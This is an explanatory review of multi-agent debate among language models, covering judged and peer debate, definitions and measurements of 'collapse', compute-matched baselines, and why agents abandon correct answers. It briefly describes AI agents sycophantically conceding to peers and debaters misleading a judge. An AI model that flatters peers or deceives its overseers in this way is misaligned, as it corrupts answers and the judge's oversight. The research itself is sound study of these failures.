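# Debate Collapse in Multi-Agent Debate and the Use of Round Limits and Hard Oracles

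## Two kinds of debate between language models, and what collapse means

In a debate between language models, two or more models exchange arguments about a question before anyone settles on an answer. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes the purpose of helping somebody assess answers they could not check alone from that of improving the answers themselves. In a *judged debate*, which serves the first purpose, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. In a *peer debate*, which serves the second, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise. The group's answer is then usually the one most of the models give at the end.

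Either kind of debate can appear to succeed when it has failed. A judge can give a clear verdict for the wrong side, and a group of models can agree on a wrong answer after debating it.

### Judged debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed judged debate as a way to train systems more capable than their human supervisors. Training on human feedback works as long as people can recognise good behaviour. Someone who couldn't program a robot to do a backflip can still tell whether it has landed one. But a long proof or a complicated plan may contain a flaw too subtle for the supervisor to notice. Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, asked in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?"

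The proposal was to have a second system look for the flaw. Its objection might itself be mistaken, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the reply may need an answer too. Carried far enough, this becomes a game with five parts:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
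4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum: training pushes each debater to maximise its own chance of winning, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge only has to weigh the line of argument that the debaters chose to contest, not everything there is to know about the two places. The debates are used to train the system, which can afterwards answer the question without an opponent.

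All of this depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues present as an open empirical question. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) soon asked whether the claim holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

The 2018 evidence came from a toy experiment that involved no language. Two debating programs saw an image of a handwritten digit. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that could not see the image. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest side won on 88.9% of the images. Tests with language models came in 2024. Quanta Magazine describes one by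 the AI company Anthropic, in which judges that had not read a story answered questions about it with 76% accuracy after hearing debaters trained to be persuasive, against 54% with no debate. This large gain came from a setting where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Qian notes that a study by Kenton and colleagues found mixed results on tasks without this information gap.

### Peer debate

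The standard form of peer debate comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. It needs only prompts, with no training or access to a model's internals. The debaters, or agents, together make up the *panel*. *Round 0* is the set of answers they give before seeing one another's. In each later *round*, every agent receives the others' latest answers and reasoning, then revises its own answer once. (Du and colleagues number the initial answers Round 1, so their round counts are one higher than those in most later papers.) *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) follows the same procedure and describes the last step explicitly as a *majority vote*, in which the answer that most agents give after the final round becomes the panel's answer.

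In one example from Du and colleagues, three copies of the same model work on a multiple-choice puzzle. Six positive integers are written on the faces of a cube. Each corner is labeled with the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there, and the eight corner numbers add up to 1001. The models must find the sum of the numbers on the faces, and the options are (A) 18, (B) 13, (C) 1001 and (D) 31.

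The right answer is D. The sum of the corners factorises into three brackets, each the sum of two opposite faces, and 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13, so the faces add up to 7 + 11 + 13 = 31. The debate went like this:

- **Round 0.** The agents answer A, C and D. One is right, and no answer has a majority.
- **Round 1.** Each agent receives the other two responses, with an instruction to use them as advice and give an updated answer. All three now say D.
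- **Vote.** D wins by three to nil.

A vote at Round 0 would have been a three-way tie, so the exchange was clearly useful. But the published example shows only the answer letters, so a reader cannot tell whether the two agents that switched did so because they followed the factorisation or for some other reason.

The same procedure can also lead an agent from a correct answer to a wrong one. In another example from the paper, two agents work out how many people attended a concert if a report of 48 overstated the number by 20%. One agent solves 1.2 × *x* = 48 and gets the correct answer, 40. The other takes 20% off 48 and gets 38.4. In the next round, the first agent says the other's method is mistaken but then does the same calculation itself. By the end, both agree on 38, and each praises the other's care in reading the percentage. Du and colleagues acknowledge that debates usually converged,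 but sometimes on a wrong answer, which the models would confidently affirm.

On average, their results favoured debate. With three agents, accuracy on arithmetic problems was 69.0% for a majority vote and 81.8% for debate. On grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 81.0% to 85.0%, but this difference was within the reported error margins because the test had only a hundred questions. The model was an early 2023 version of ChatGPT, and Qian lists several later evaluations in which debate did not reliably beat a single well-prompted model or repeated independent sampling.

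### Why the two forms need separate treatment

In a judged debate, the danger is that a debater misleads the judge. The debaters need not believe anything or change their answers. A debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through the holiday debate should lose, because the switch concedes that the original answer was not the best one. It is fine for the debaters to disagree through the final statement. The result is only as good as the judge's ability to tell a sound argument from one that is merely convincing.

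A peer debate usually has no outside judge. Each agent both argues and votes, so when agents mislead one another, their errors spread to the vote. The procedure relies on agents changing their answers, but those changes can also make it fail, as the concert example shows.

A remedy for one form of debate may be useless or harmful in the other. Telling debaters to hold their positions suits a contest before a judge, but if no one on a peer panel ever changes its answer, the discussion uses extra compute and produces the same result as a vote. Evidence from one form is also hard to apply to the other. A finding that a judge does better after hearing two sides is weak evidence about whether three copies of a model will persuade each other of a wrong answer. In hybrid systems, agents discuss a question and a judge model then decides, so both kinds of error can occur.

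### Three meanings of "collapse"

Researchers use the word *collapse* for debates that go wrong, but they don't all count the same debates.

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) gives the narrowest definition of collapse. In its experiments, panels of three copies of one model debate multiple-choice questions from Round 0 to Round 3. A debate collapses if the majority is right at Round 0 and wrong at Round 3. A change from a wrong majority to a right one is called a *correction*.

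Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Variance*, use "collapse" much more broadly, for any debate whose final decision rests on erroneous reasoning. Their experiments compare debates that ended in a wrong answer with debates that ended in a right one, regardless of the agents' initial answers. The paper also mentions panels that loop through conflicting arguments and never converge.

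*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes "disagreement collapse" in a study of sycophancy, a model's trained tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to. The paper describes debates that reach consensus too early, before the disagreement has helped. Its formal definition is broader and covers every debate that begins with the agents divided and at least one of them right, but does not end with all of them right. This includes debates in which the agents still disagree after the last round.

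The table applies the three definitions to some possible debates among three agents, assuming that agents who are wrong all give the same wrong answer.

| Agents right at Round 0 | Agents right after the last round | Correct majority became wrong (Li) | Final decision wrong (Tang) | Disagreement did not end in correct agreement (Yao) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | no | yes | yes |
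| 2 | 2 | no | no | yes |
| 0 | 0 | no | yes | no |
| 3 | 1 | yes | yes | no |

The differences are large enough that figures from different papers can't be compared. Yao and colleagues, for instance, report a collapse rate of 86% for pairs of agents running on Llama 3.3-70B in a test of commonsense reasoning. That rate covers only the questions on which one agent started out right and the other wrong. The pairs' accuracy on the test was 83.7%, compared with 85.0% for the model on its own.

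From here on, *collapse* without qualification has the meaning Li and colleagues give it. Their definition compares the same panel before and after the discussion, so it isolates harm that arose during the debate. It excludes a panel that was wrong from the start and stayed wrong, because the debate did not cause that failure. The same comparison also identifies corrections, which can be set beside the collapses in a table of transitions.

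The narrow definition of collapse excludes some failures that the broader uses help cover. If only one agent has the right answer and gives it up, the debate has not collapsed, since there was no correct majority to lose, but Yao and colleagues' measure still counts the loss. The concert debate is similar, because two agents with different answers have no majority. With three agents, a tie needs some rule, and Li and colleagues break ties alphabetically, which would have made A the starting answer in the cube example. Yao and colleagues also extend their measure to debates with a judge, where it gives the share of disputed questions on which the judge sides with a wrong answer even though a right one was available. Tang and colleagues also consider the course of a debate, including deadlock, which an operator can see without knowing the right answer. Detecting a collapse in the narrow sense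 requires an answer key, so researchers measure it on test questions, and an operator can only estimate the risk on new ones.

### Round limits and hard oracles

Two safeguards against these failures are to stop the debate early and to bring in a check from outside it.

A round limit in a peer debate is meant to give agents time to see arguments they had missed, but end the debate before they merely repeat and reinforce what the others have said. It also saves computation, but it prevents some late corrections. In a judged debate, a limit keeps the transcript short enough for the judge to follow and forces the debaters to pick the point that matters most. The limit provides no information about who is right in either kind of debate, so if the majority is already wrong when the debate stops, the error remains.

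A *hard oracle* can supply that information, at least for some disputed points. It is an outside check whose verdict does not depend on how persuasive an argument is. Three everyday examples:

- Two agents disagree about the total of an invoice, and a calculator adds it up.
- One agent claims that a program handles an empty file, the other denies it, and somebody runs the program on an empty file.
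- A debater quotes a sentence from a contract, and a text search shows whether the sentence is there.

Irving and colleagues observe that two programs playing Go are in effect debating which opening move is best, with the rules of Go in place of a judge. Even a novice can count the final score, and persuasive argument can't change it.

A check of this kind settles only the point it checks. In the digit experiment, the debaters could not lie about a pixel, but a dishonest debater could still choose which pixels to show. On about one image in nine, some false label beat the true one, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Likewise, a genuine quotation can mislead, and a faulty program can pass a badly chosen test.

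The mathematical theory of debate also uses an oracle, which is easy to confuse with a hard oracle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) models both debaters as oracle Turing machines, idealised computers that can query an outside source and take its replies as given. When the source represents people answering small questions, it is called a *human-judgement oracle*. The theory assumes that its answers are reliable and that getting each one takes substantial effort, so a good debate should need few of them. Real people get tired, misread things and respond to confident phrasing, so the assumption of reliability may fail. A calculator can also be the wrong tool for a question, but a debater's arguments cannot change its output.

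## Measuring whether a debate helped or did harm

A panel that answers three quarters of its questions correctly after a debate may have done better before it. Finding out takes a set of test questions with known answers and a record of what each agent said at Round 0. The procedure that Li and colleagues use has four steps:

1. Save every agent's Round 0 answer.
2. Run the debate for the planned number of rounds and save the final answers.
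3. Find the majority answer at both points, with the same rules for ties and unreadable replies.
4. Put each question into one of four cells: collapse, correction, *preserved* (right before and after) or *unrepaired* (wrong before and after, even if the panel moved from one wrong answer to another).

In one run, three copies of GLM-4.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, debated 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

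| | Right after Round 3 | Wrong after Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at Round 0 | 146 preserved | 6 collapses | 152 |
| Wrong at Round 0 | 5 corrections | 43 unrepaired | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

Accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%, a difference of one question, but eleven group answers switched between right and wrong during the debate. Six went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, so the two accuracy figures alone don't show how much the debate changed the answers.

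The change in accuracy equals corrections minus collapses, divided by the number of questions, which here is (5 − 6) / 200. A debate with no changes and a debate with forty collapses and forty corrections would both give a change of zero.

Each count also needs its own denominator. The GLM-4.6 panel lost 6 of 152 correct majorities (3.9%) and repaired 5 of 48 wrong ones (10.4%). It was more than twice as likely to repair a wrong answer as to lose a right one, and accuracy still fell, because it had so many more right answers to lose. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out the break-even point for individual agents, and the same arithmetic applies to majorities. A debate lowers accuracy when the panel's initial accuracy is above

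correction rate / (correction rate + collapse rate).

For GLM-4.6 this comes to about 73%, and the panel started at 76%. The better a panel is at the start, the lower its collapse rate has to be for debate to help. But both rates depend on the questions, so a break-even point measured on an easy test may not hold on a hard one.

With only eleven changed answers, a six-to-five split is about what chance would produce, so this run is not evidence that debate hurts GLM-4.6. Only questions whose answers switched between right and wrong affect the net result, so a test set has to be large enough to contain a fair number of them.

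The rules in step 3 can change the result. Li and colleagues ran three panels of mixed models on 200 questions each, and 20 to 28 of the questions started with a tie for the leading answer. Breaking those ties alphabetically gave net gains of 14, 6 and 0 questions, while counting them as wrong gave 22, 8 and 7. Unreadable replies can also affect the result. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, a panel of DeepSeek V4 Flash agents made 47 corrections and 10 collapses, and its accuracy rose from 56.1% to 74.7%. But 40 of the 87 questions counted as initially wrong had no readable majority at the start, so some of the corrections may only mean that the agents stated an answer more legibly later.

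### How often panels collapse, and a screen to predict it

Counting how often agents change their answers does not measure harm. In Li and colleagues' debates, panels of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B changed their answers at almost the same rate (0.705 and 0.726), but the Llama panels lost 8.5% of their correct majorities and the Sonnet panels lost 2.2%.

In its largest count, the study recorded 253 collapses in 6,925 MMLU-Pro debates produced by six models. Four small open-weight models account for all but two of the collapses. A separate comparison covers 14 models from seven families, and the table gives the average share of correct majorities that each family lost. The middle column comes from a screen that Li and colleagues ran before the debates.

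| Family | Models | Answers changed under probing | Correct majorities lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1 | 11% | 0.0% |
| Google | 2 | 29% | 0.3% |
| OpenAI | 2 | 35% | 1.5% |
| Anthropic | 1 | 45% | 2.2% |
| Meta | 1 | 77% | 8.5% |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 1 | 47% | 10.2% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 6 | 70% | 25.1% |

The Qwen figure, which makes the spread look enormous, is mostly an artefact. Four of the six Qwen models ran with their thinking mode on and apparently with a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply (a token is a word or piece of a word). Most replies stopped before the model had stated a final answer, so the scoring program used whatever option letter it found. When Li and colleagues reran the four models with thinking off, their collapse rates fell from 22–48% to 2.4–6.5%. With the reruns and the two unaffected models, the Qwen average is about 4%, below Meta and Phi.

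Family names are also a poor guide because a family's row may cover only one model. The Anthropic row is a single model with two collapses in 93 chances, while Claude Haiku 4.5, which appears elsewhere in the study but not among the 14, lost 11.2% of its correct majorities. The questions were not a random sample either, since the researchers picked each model's questions from those on which it changed its answer most readily when challenged. It would be better to choose a debater by running the transition table on the exact model, settings and kind of question to be used.

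The screen is meant to avoid some of that work. It asks a single model a question, then challenges the answer in eight ways. The challenges come in four strengths, from a vague doubt to a confident claim that another option is right, and each strength is used once alone and once with a note that other agents agree. The score is the share of challenges after which the model changes its answer.

Across the seven families, the ranking by the screen's score closely matched the ranking by collapse rate, with a rank correlation of 0.893, where 1 would mean an identical order. Initial accuracy correlated with collapse rate nearly as strongly, at −0.821, with less accurate families collapsing more often. After adjusting for initial accuracy, the score's correlation was 0.767 (p = 0.088), which is inconclusive with only seven data points. The two measures predicted different orders for 26 of the 91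 pairs of models. Collapse rates matched the score's order in 14 of those pairs and initial accuracy's in 11, with one tie.

Li and colleagues therefore recommend the screen only for deciding which models deserve a closer look. The number of model replies it needs limits its use further. For 200 questions, the full version takes about 16,200 replies, while debating the same questions takes about 3,000 and measures collapses and corrections directly. A light version takes 1,800 and could be worth running when there are many candidate models, but initial accuracy is the sensible place to start because any test run already measures it.

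### Warning signs without an answer key

For live questions, Tang and colleagues propose three measures of uncertainty that need only the agents' answers. In this setup, *N* agents give initial answers and then debate for *T* rounds.

The first measure concerns agents who change their minds. The *flip rate* counts every case in which an agent's answer differs from one round to the next, and divides by the number of opportunities:

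*F* = changes of answer between consecutive rounds / *N*(*T* − 1)

The sum in the paper's definition starts at Round 1, so it leaves out changes between Round 0 and Round 1, when the agents first respond to one another. An implementation should probably start the sum at Round 0 and divide by *NT*. Tang and colleagues combine *F* with *M*, the share of agents whose last answer differs from their first, in a weighted average, λ*F* + (1 − λ)*M*. *M* includes an early change unless the agent later changes back.

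*Peer disagreement* is the share of pairs of agents that give different answers in a round:

*C* = pairs that disagree / [*N*(*N* − 1) / 2]

With three agents, it is 0 if they all agree, 2/3 if one dissents, and 1 if all three differ. The paper averages it over all rounds, including Round 0.

*System-level uncertainty* describes the final vote and is the average of three numbers:

*U* = (*H* + *D* + *L*) / 3

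- *H* is the normalised entropy of the final answers, −Σ *p* log *p* / log *K*, where *p* is the share of agents giving each answer and *K* is the number of candidate answers. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes are spread evenly.
- *D* is 1 if any agent dissents and 0 if none does.
- *L* is the share of agents whose removal would change the group's answer.

Suppose four of five agents end on B and one on C, and those are the only two answers under consideration. Then *H* is 0.72, *D* is 1 and *L* is 0, so *U* is 0.57. If the fifth agent had also ended on B, *U* would have been 0.

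Tang and colleagues tested the measures on five-round debates, mainly with five agents built on different open models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, system-level uncertainty averaged 0.67 in debates that ended in a wrong answer and 0.09 in those that ended in a right one. Higher scores on all three measures were also associated with lower accuracy on tests of common misconceptions and commonsense knowledge.

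Much of this wide gap comes from how *U* is defined. A single dissenter adds at least a third to *U*, and *U* cannot exceed 1. An average of 0.67 means at least two thirds of the failed debates ended with the agents still disagreeing, and an average of 0.09 means at most 27% of the successful ones did. An operator could have caught most of those failures by looking at the final votes. The panel got only 68.4% of the word problems right, which is low for models of this kind, so its failures may not be typical of a panel that works well.

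The failures that matter most for collapse are those in which all the agents agree. System-level uncertainty is 0 whenever a panel is unanimous, whether its answer is right or wrong. The cube and concert debates both score 0, although only the cube debate ended on the right answer. If agents agree on a wrong answer from Round 0 and never change it, the flip rate and peer disagreement are also 0.

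Disagreement at the start of a debate (Round 0) seems to predict collapse better than the average flip rate under the eight challenges. Li and colleagues measured how well each identified the correct majorities that later collapsed, using nine models and 200 questions per model. Round 0 disagreement had an AUC of 0.878, compared with 0.707 for the flip rate. (An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.) The exact figures are shaky because there were few collapses, at most seven for any one model.

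That test also covers only majorities that were right to begin with, and an operator can't know which ones were. A dissenter may move a panel from a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse. In the traces that included the rerun Qwen models, the majority had already changed by Round 1 in 16 of 22 collapses and in 17 of 23 corrections. Early movement is a sign that the debate may change the answer, but it barely helps predict whether the change will be a collapse or a correction. An operator could reasonably use it to choose which questions to send to a person or a hard oracle. Using it to cut debates short is riskier, because corrections can far outnumber collapses. In 6,525 debates among small models, stopping at Round 0 would have prevented 251 collapses but also 804 corrections.

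### What a debate has to beat

A debate that corrects clearly more answers than it makes wrong may still not have been worth running. The transition table compares the final vote with the Round 0 vote, which uses far less computation. Three agents who answer and then debate for three rounds make twelve model calls, while the Round 0 vote takes only three. Li and colleagues did not test what a single model could have done with the same computation as the full debate.

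A fair test compares the debate with two baselines. The first is a single model with a good prompt and enough room to reason. The second is *self-consistency*, in which the same model answers the question many times independently and the most common answer is chosen. If the debate beats one short answer but not self-consistency, the benefit came from having more answers, and the agents did not need to read each other's.

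Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's reanalysis of results published by Choi and colleagues in 2025 shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. A vote over the same five agents' Round 0 answers was right 74.7% of the time, so the discussion lowered accuracy by about three points on average. Comparing the debate only with the single answer would have shown a gain of more than four points.

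A vote over the Round 0 answers is cheaper than the debate, so a debate that beats it has not yet passed the test. The vote needs as many samples as the debate's tokens would buy. If *K* agents give *T* answers each, counting Round 0, and read only their peers' latest replies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the number as

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

where *r* is the length of a reply as a share of prompt and reply together. The first term counts the answers the agents write and the second counts what they read. With three agents, Round 0 and three more rounds, a prompt of 200 tokens and replies of 300, *r* is 0.6 and *k* is 12 + 10.8, or about 23. The debate should be able to beat a vote over 23 independent answers. If the agents reread the whole transcript every round, the figure is about 44.

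The token count also needs to be defined carefully. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) counts everything the agents generate, including hidden reasoning, messages to each other and the text of calls to outside tools, and enforces the limit on each task. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts each message twice, because one agent writes it and another reads it.

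Token use is hard to match exactly on commercial models. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared one agent with a chain of agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, under the same limit on thinking tokens. At the lowest limit, 100 tokens, the chain got 46.2% correct and the single agent 33.3%. But by the paper's estimate, the chain also wrote about 750 tokens of visible text, compared with about 200 for the single agent. At limits of 1,000 tokens and above, the single agent did better.

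The baseline often doesn't need to use exactly the same resources as the debate. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, a claimed benefit can be rejected if a baseline does at least as well as the debate without using more resources. To support the claim, the debate has to beat a baseline that used at least as many resources.

### Results at equal budgets

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) is the broadest of the recent comparisons between debate and voting, with 23 open-weight models. Three copies of a model each gave an initial answer and revised it twice, for nine answers in all. The control was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

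| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate beat a single answer by three to seven points on every task except arithmetic, where the models had little room to improve. It had no reliable advantage over the vote on any task, and it scored 2.3 points lower on commonsense questions. The comparison favored debate, which used 3.4 times as many tokens in total. The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but the debaters also read one another's replies.

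Ferreira and colleagues also found an error that could have made debate look worse than it was. Long transcripts had overflowed the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) without warning. Before they fixed this, debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points on average, and afterwards the two were about level. Anyone who finds that debate does harm should check for the same error before accepting the result.

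In other recent work, debate and voting performed about equally. In a *PACE* experiment with one open-weight model, debate scored 1.5 points below voting on MMLU-Pro when both used the same number of tokens. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), the difference between debate and voting ranged from −0.40 to +0.67 points across six context window sizes, and the margin of error included zero each time. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) gave both methods the same ceiling and found debate slightly ahead on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. Debate might therefore be useful if one could tell in advance which questions to use it on.

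Comparing debate with a single long answer gives less consistent results. In *Think More or Read More?*, Falcon3-7B, a small open model, solved 81.5% of word problems with one long chain of reasoning and 91.4% in a debate. Lengthening the chain did not help, because its accuracy stopped improving after a few hundred tokens. Voting over independent answers gave the same gain as debate without any discussion. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports the opposite for a Qwen model on hard academic questions. One agent told to work carefully and check its answer reached 66.7% with 619 tokens, while a debate reached 60.7% with 17,401. The same instructions lowered a Ministral model's score on hard word problems from 24.7% to 18.7%. The single model's prompt therefore needs testing too, and a vote is a steadier benchmark than a single long answer.

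Du and colleagues (2023) compared debate with a vote that used one answer per agent, while the debaters could also revise their answers. Wang and colleagues (2024) found that one agent with a strong prompt almost matched the best discussion method they tried. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed three other evaluations and found that debate beat a vote or another sampled baseline in 21% of the comparisons by Smit and colleagues (2024), 19% of those by Zhang and colleagues (2025) and 17% of those by Yang and colleagues (2025), although the three studies matched budgets in different ways. His wider audit of nine studies also includes multi-agent designs other than debate. In 53 of the 123 cases where a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer, the advantage disappeared once the single model could take several samples.

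It seems fairly safe to say that when copies of a model answer a closed question, debate should be used only if it has been shown to beat a vote. It is less clear whether this holds for the strongest current models on much harder problems. Ferreira and colleagues deliberately chose small models because large ones make too few mistakes on these tests for a difference to show.

All these tests also give every agent the same question and nothing else. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that the agents' messages then can't contain any information about the answer that wasn't already in the prompt. Discussion may still help a model use that information better, but so may further independent attempts. When each agent holds only part of the evidence, messages can supply information that the other agents lack. For example, if three agents each know one binary digit and the question is whether the sum is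 odd or even, no agent can do better than guess until they talk.

Debate may not be enough even when agents hold different evidence. *PACE* tests this with Hidden Profile, a task that divides the evidence among the agents. Debate beat a set of independent answers that used less compute, but it did worse than a control in which the agents received messages with mismatched content, and worse than picking one of the four options at random.

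## Why agents give up correct answers

In the concert debate, an agent with the right answer called its peer's method mistaken and then used that method itself. The transcript doesn't show why it switched. The agent may have deferred to its peer, or it may have lost track of its own calculation after reading another one. An operator needs to know which, because telling agents to be less agreeable won't help if any long prompt confuses them.

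The table lists the main ways a panel can lose a right answer. In the last one, no agent has to change its mind.

| Cause | What it looks like in a transcript | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity: the agent changes its answer because others hold a different one | It moves to the most common answer and gives no reason, or one that ignores its earlier working | Show it the others' answers without their reasoning, or vary the number of peers it sees |
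| Sycophancy: the agent gives way out of trained agreeableness | It praises and concedes, even to a single peer, and may declare agreement while keeping its answer | Change the instructions about tone and keep the question the same |
| Added text unsettles the agent | Answers scatter, some of them to values that no peer proposed | Replace the peers' replies with text about something else |
| The agent answers differently when asked again | It changes its answer without taking up anything a peer wrote | Have it revise with only its own last reply in view |
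| The vote discards the answer | An agent still holds the right answer at the end, but in a minority | Compare the vote with the full set of final answers |

These signs overlap. An agent can also switch because a peer's wrong argument looks sound, and the reasons it writes down may be unrelated to the switch. Controlled comparisons give better evidence. Qian describes one by Hao and colleagues (2026), in which agents reconsider alone, see only their peers' positions, or see their peers' full reasoning.

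### Ten copies of one model, with two controls

*The Cost of Consensus* separates several of these causes in an experiment with three small open-weight models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B. Ten copies of one model answered a question alone and then revised their answers twice. (The paper calls this three rounds, because it counts the first answers as a round.) The questions came from GSM-Hard, which puts large and unusual numbers into grade-school word problems, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult questions in mathematics, physics, logic, econometrics and accounting. The agents revised under three conditions:

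- In the *debate*, each agent saw its own last answer along with the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of the other nine.
- In *private revision*, which the paper calls self-correction, each agent saw only its own last answer.
- In the *unrelated-text* control, each agent saw reasoning about other problems in place of its peers' replies.

The table gives the accuracy of the final vote in per cent, with a single agent's first answer for comparison.

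| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated text | Private revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

Debate more than doubled Qwen's score on GSM-Hard, but so did private revision. Part of that gain may come from giving agents more space to write out their reasoning, since the first prompt limited them to four lines and the revision prompt did not. Debate didn't have the best score in any row, and it used two to three times as many tokens as private revision. The Llama differences could be due to chance, because that model answered only 100 questions per test, three times each.

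The paper's summary reports that agents adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time, abandoned correct answers up to 70.0% of the time, and lost up to 32.3 percentage points of accuracy in the vote. The first maximum is from Qwen on MMLU-Hard, and the other two are from Ministral on GSM-Hard. All figures below are percentages, except the last column, which is in percentage points.

| Test and model | Matched the majority | Agreement after debate | Agreement after private revision | Correct answers lost in debate | Oracle gap after debate |
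|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 73.4 | 83.5 | 73.0 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 58.4 | 67.6 | 46.5 | 10.9 | 9.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 26.5 | 42.3 | 55.2 | 70.0 | 32.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 85.5 | 90.1 | 81.7 | 12.9 | 13.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 70.2 | 79.6 | 64.0 | 21.4 | 24.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 80.5 | 83.5 | 84.1 | 14.8 | 19.0 |

The 85.5% figure probably overstates conformity by including many agents that never changed their answers. The main text defines the rate as the chance that an agent abandons its own reasoning for its peers' most common answer. The appendix reports the same rate for other panels but counts every agent whose answer matches the majority's, whether or not it changed. The main figures appear to use the same count. When Qwen agents on MMLU-Hard read about unrelated problems, the rate was 25.4%, about what chance would give with four options.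 Before the agents had seen one another's answers, 87.2% of them already agreed with the most common one.

The two agreement columns are a better guide. On GSM-Hard, 67.6% of Llama agents ended on the panel's most common answer after a debate, versus 46.5% after private revision. Reading their peers' responses clearly increased agreement among these agents without making the vote more accurate. Qwen shows a smaller effect in the same direction. With Ministral on MMLU-Hard, debate and private revision produced almost the same agreement, so its 80.5% is weak evidence of conformity.

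The experiment also varied how many peers each Qwen agent could read. On MMLU-Hard, agreement rose from 81.6% with two peers to 85.4% with four and 90.1% with nine, while accuracy stayed at about 60%. This is probably the clearest sign of conformity in the study, because reading more peers increased agreement without improving accuracy.

Some models may collapse more than others because they yield easily to any challenge, rather than because they are more swayed by how many agents agree. In the screen that Li and colleagues ran before their debates, a note that other agents agreed tended to increase answer changes in 21 of 22 models. But across the 14 models with matched debates, the size of that increase had almost no correlation with the collapse rate (0.02), while the overall rate of answer changes had a correlation of 0.86.

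Ministral failed differently on GSM-Hard. Of the agents that were right after the first revision, 70.0% were wrong after the second. Their answers scattered, leaving agreement 13 points lower than after private revision. If the agents had been following a majority, agreement should have risen. Accuracy was 48.3% with private revision, 31.3% with unrelated text and 20.7% with debate. This suggests that adding text, even if it had nothing to do with the question, accounted for roughly 17 of the 28 points lost between private revision and debate.

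The unrelated text, however, was coherent reasoning about other problems, which could supply a useful method as well as a distraction. Qwen did better on GSM-Hard with it than in either of the other conditions. The control shows that peers' replies were no more useful to Qwen than reasoning about other problems, but it can't show how Qwen would respond to meaningless text of the same length.

Agents give up some correct answers even without peers or added text. Qwen agents on GSM-Hard lost 6.9% of their correct answers in debate, 7.1% when shown unrelated text and 6.2% in private revision. An operator who saw only the debate transcripts might blame peer pressure for all of the losses, though nearly as many would have happened without debate.

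An output limit can also cause what looks like a failure of reasoning. In an earlier run on MMLU-Hard with a limit of 350 tokens per reply, 82.2% of Ministral's final replies in debate were cut off before they reached an answer, because reading their peers' replies made the agents write more. Debate trailed private revision by 26.3 points in that run, but by only 3.3 points with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

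### What the vote discards

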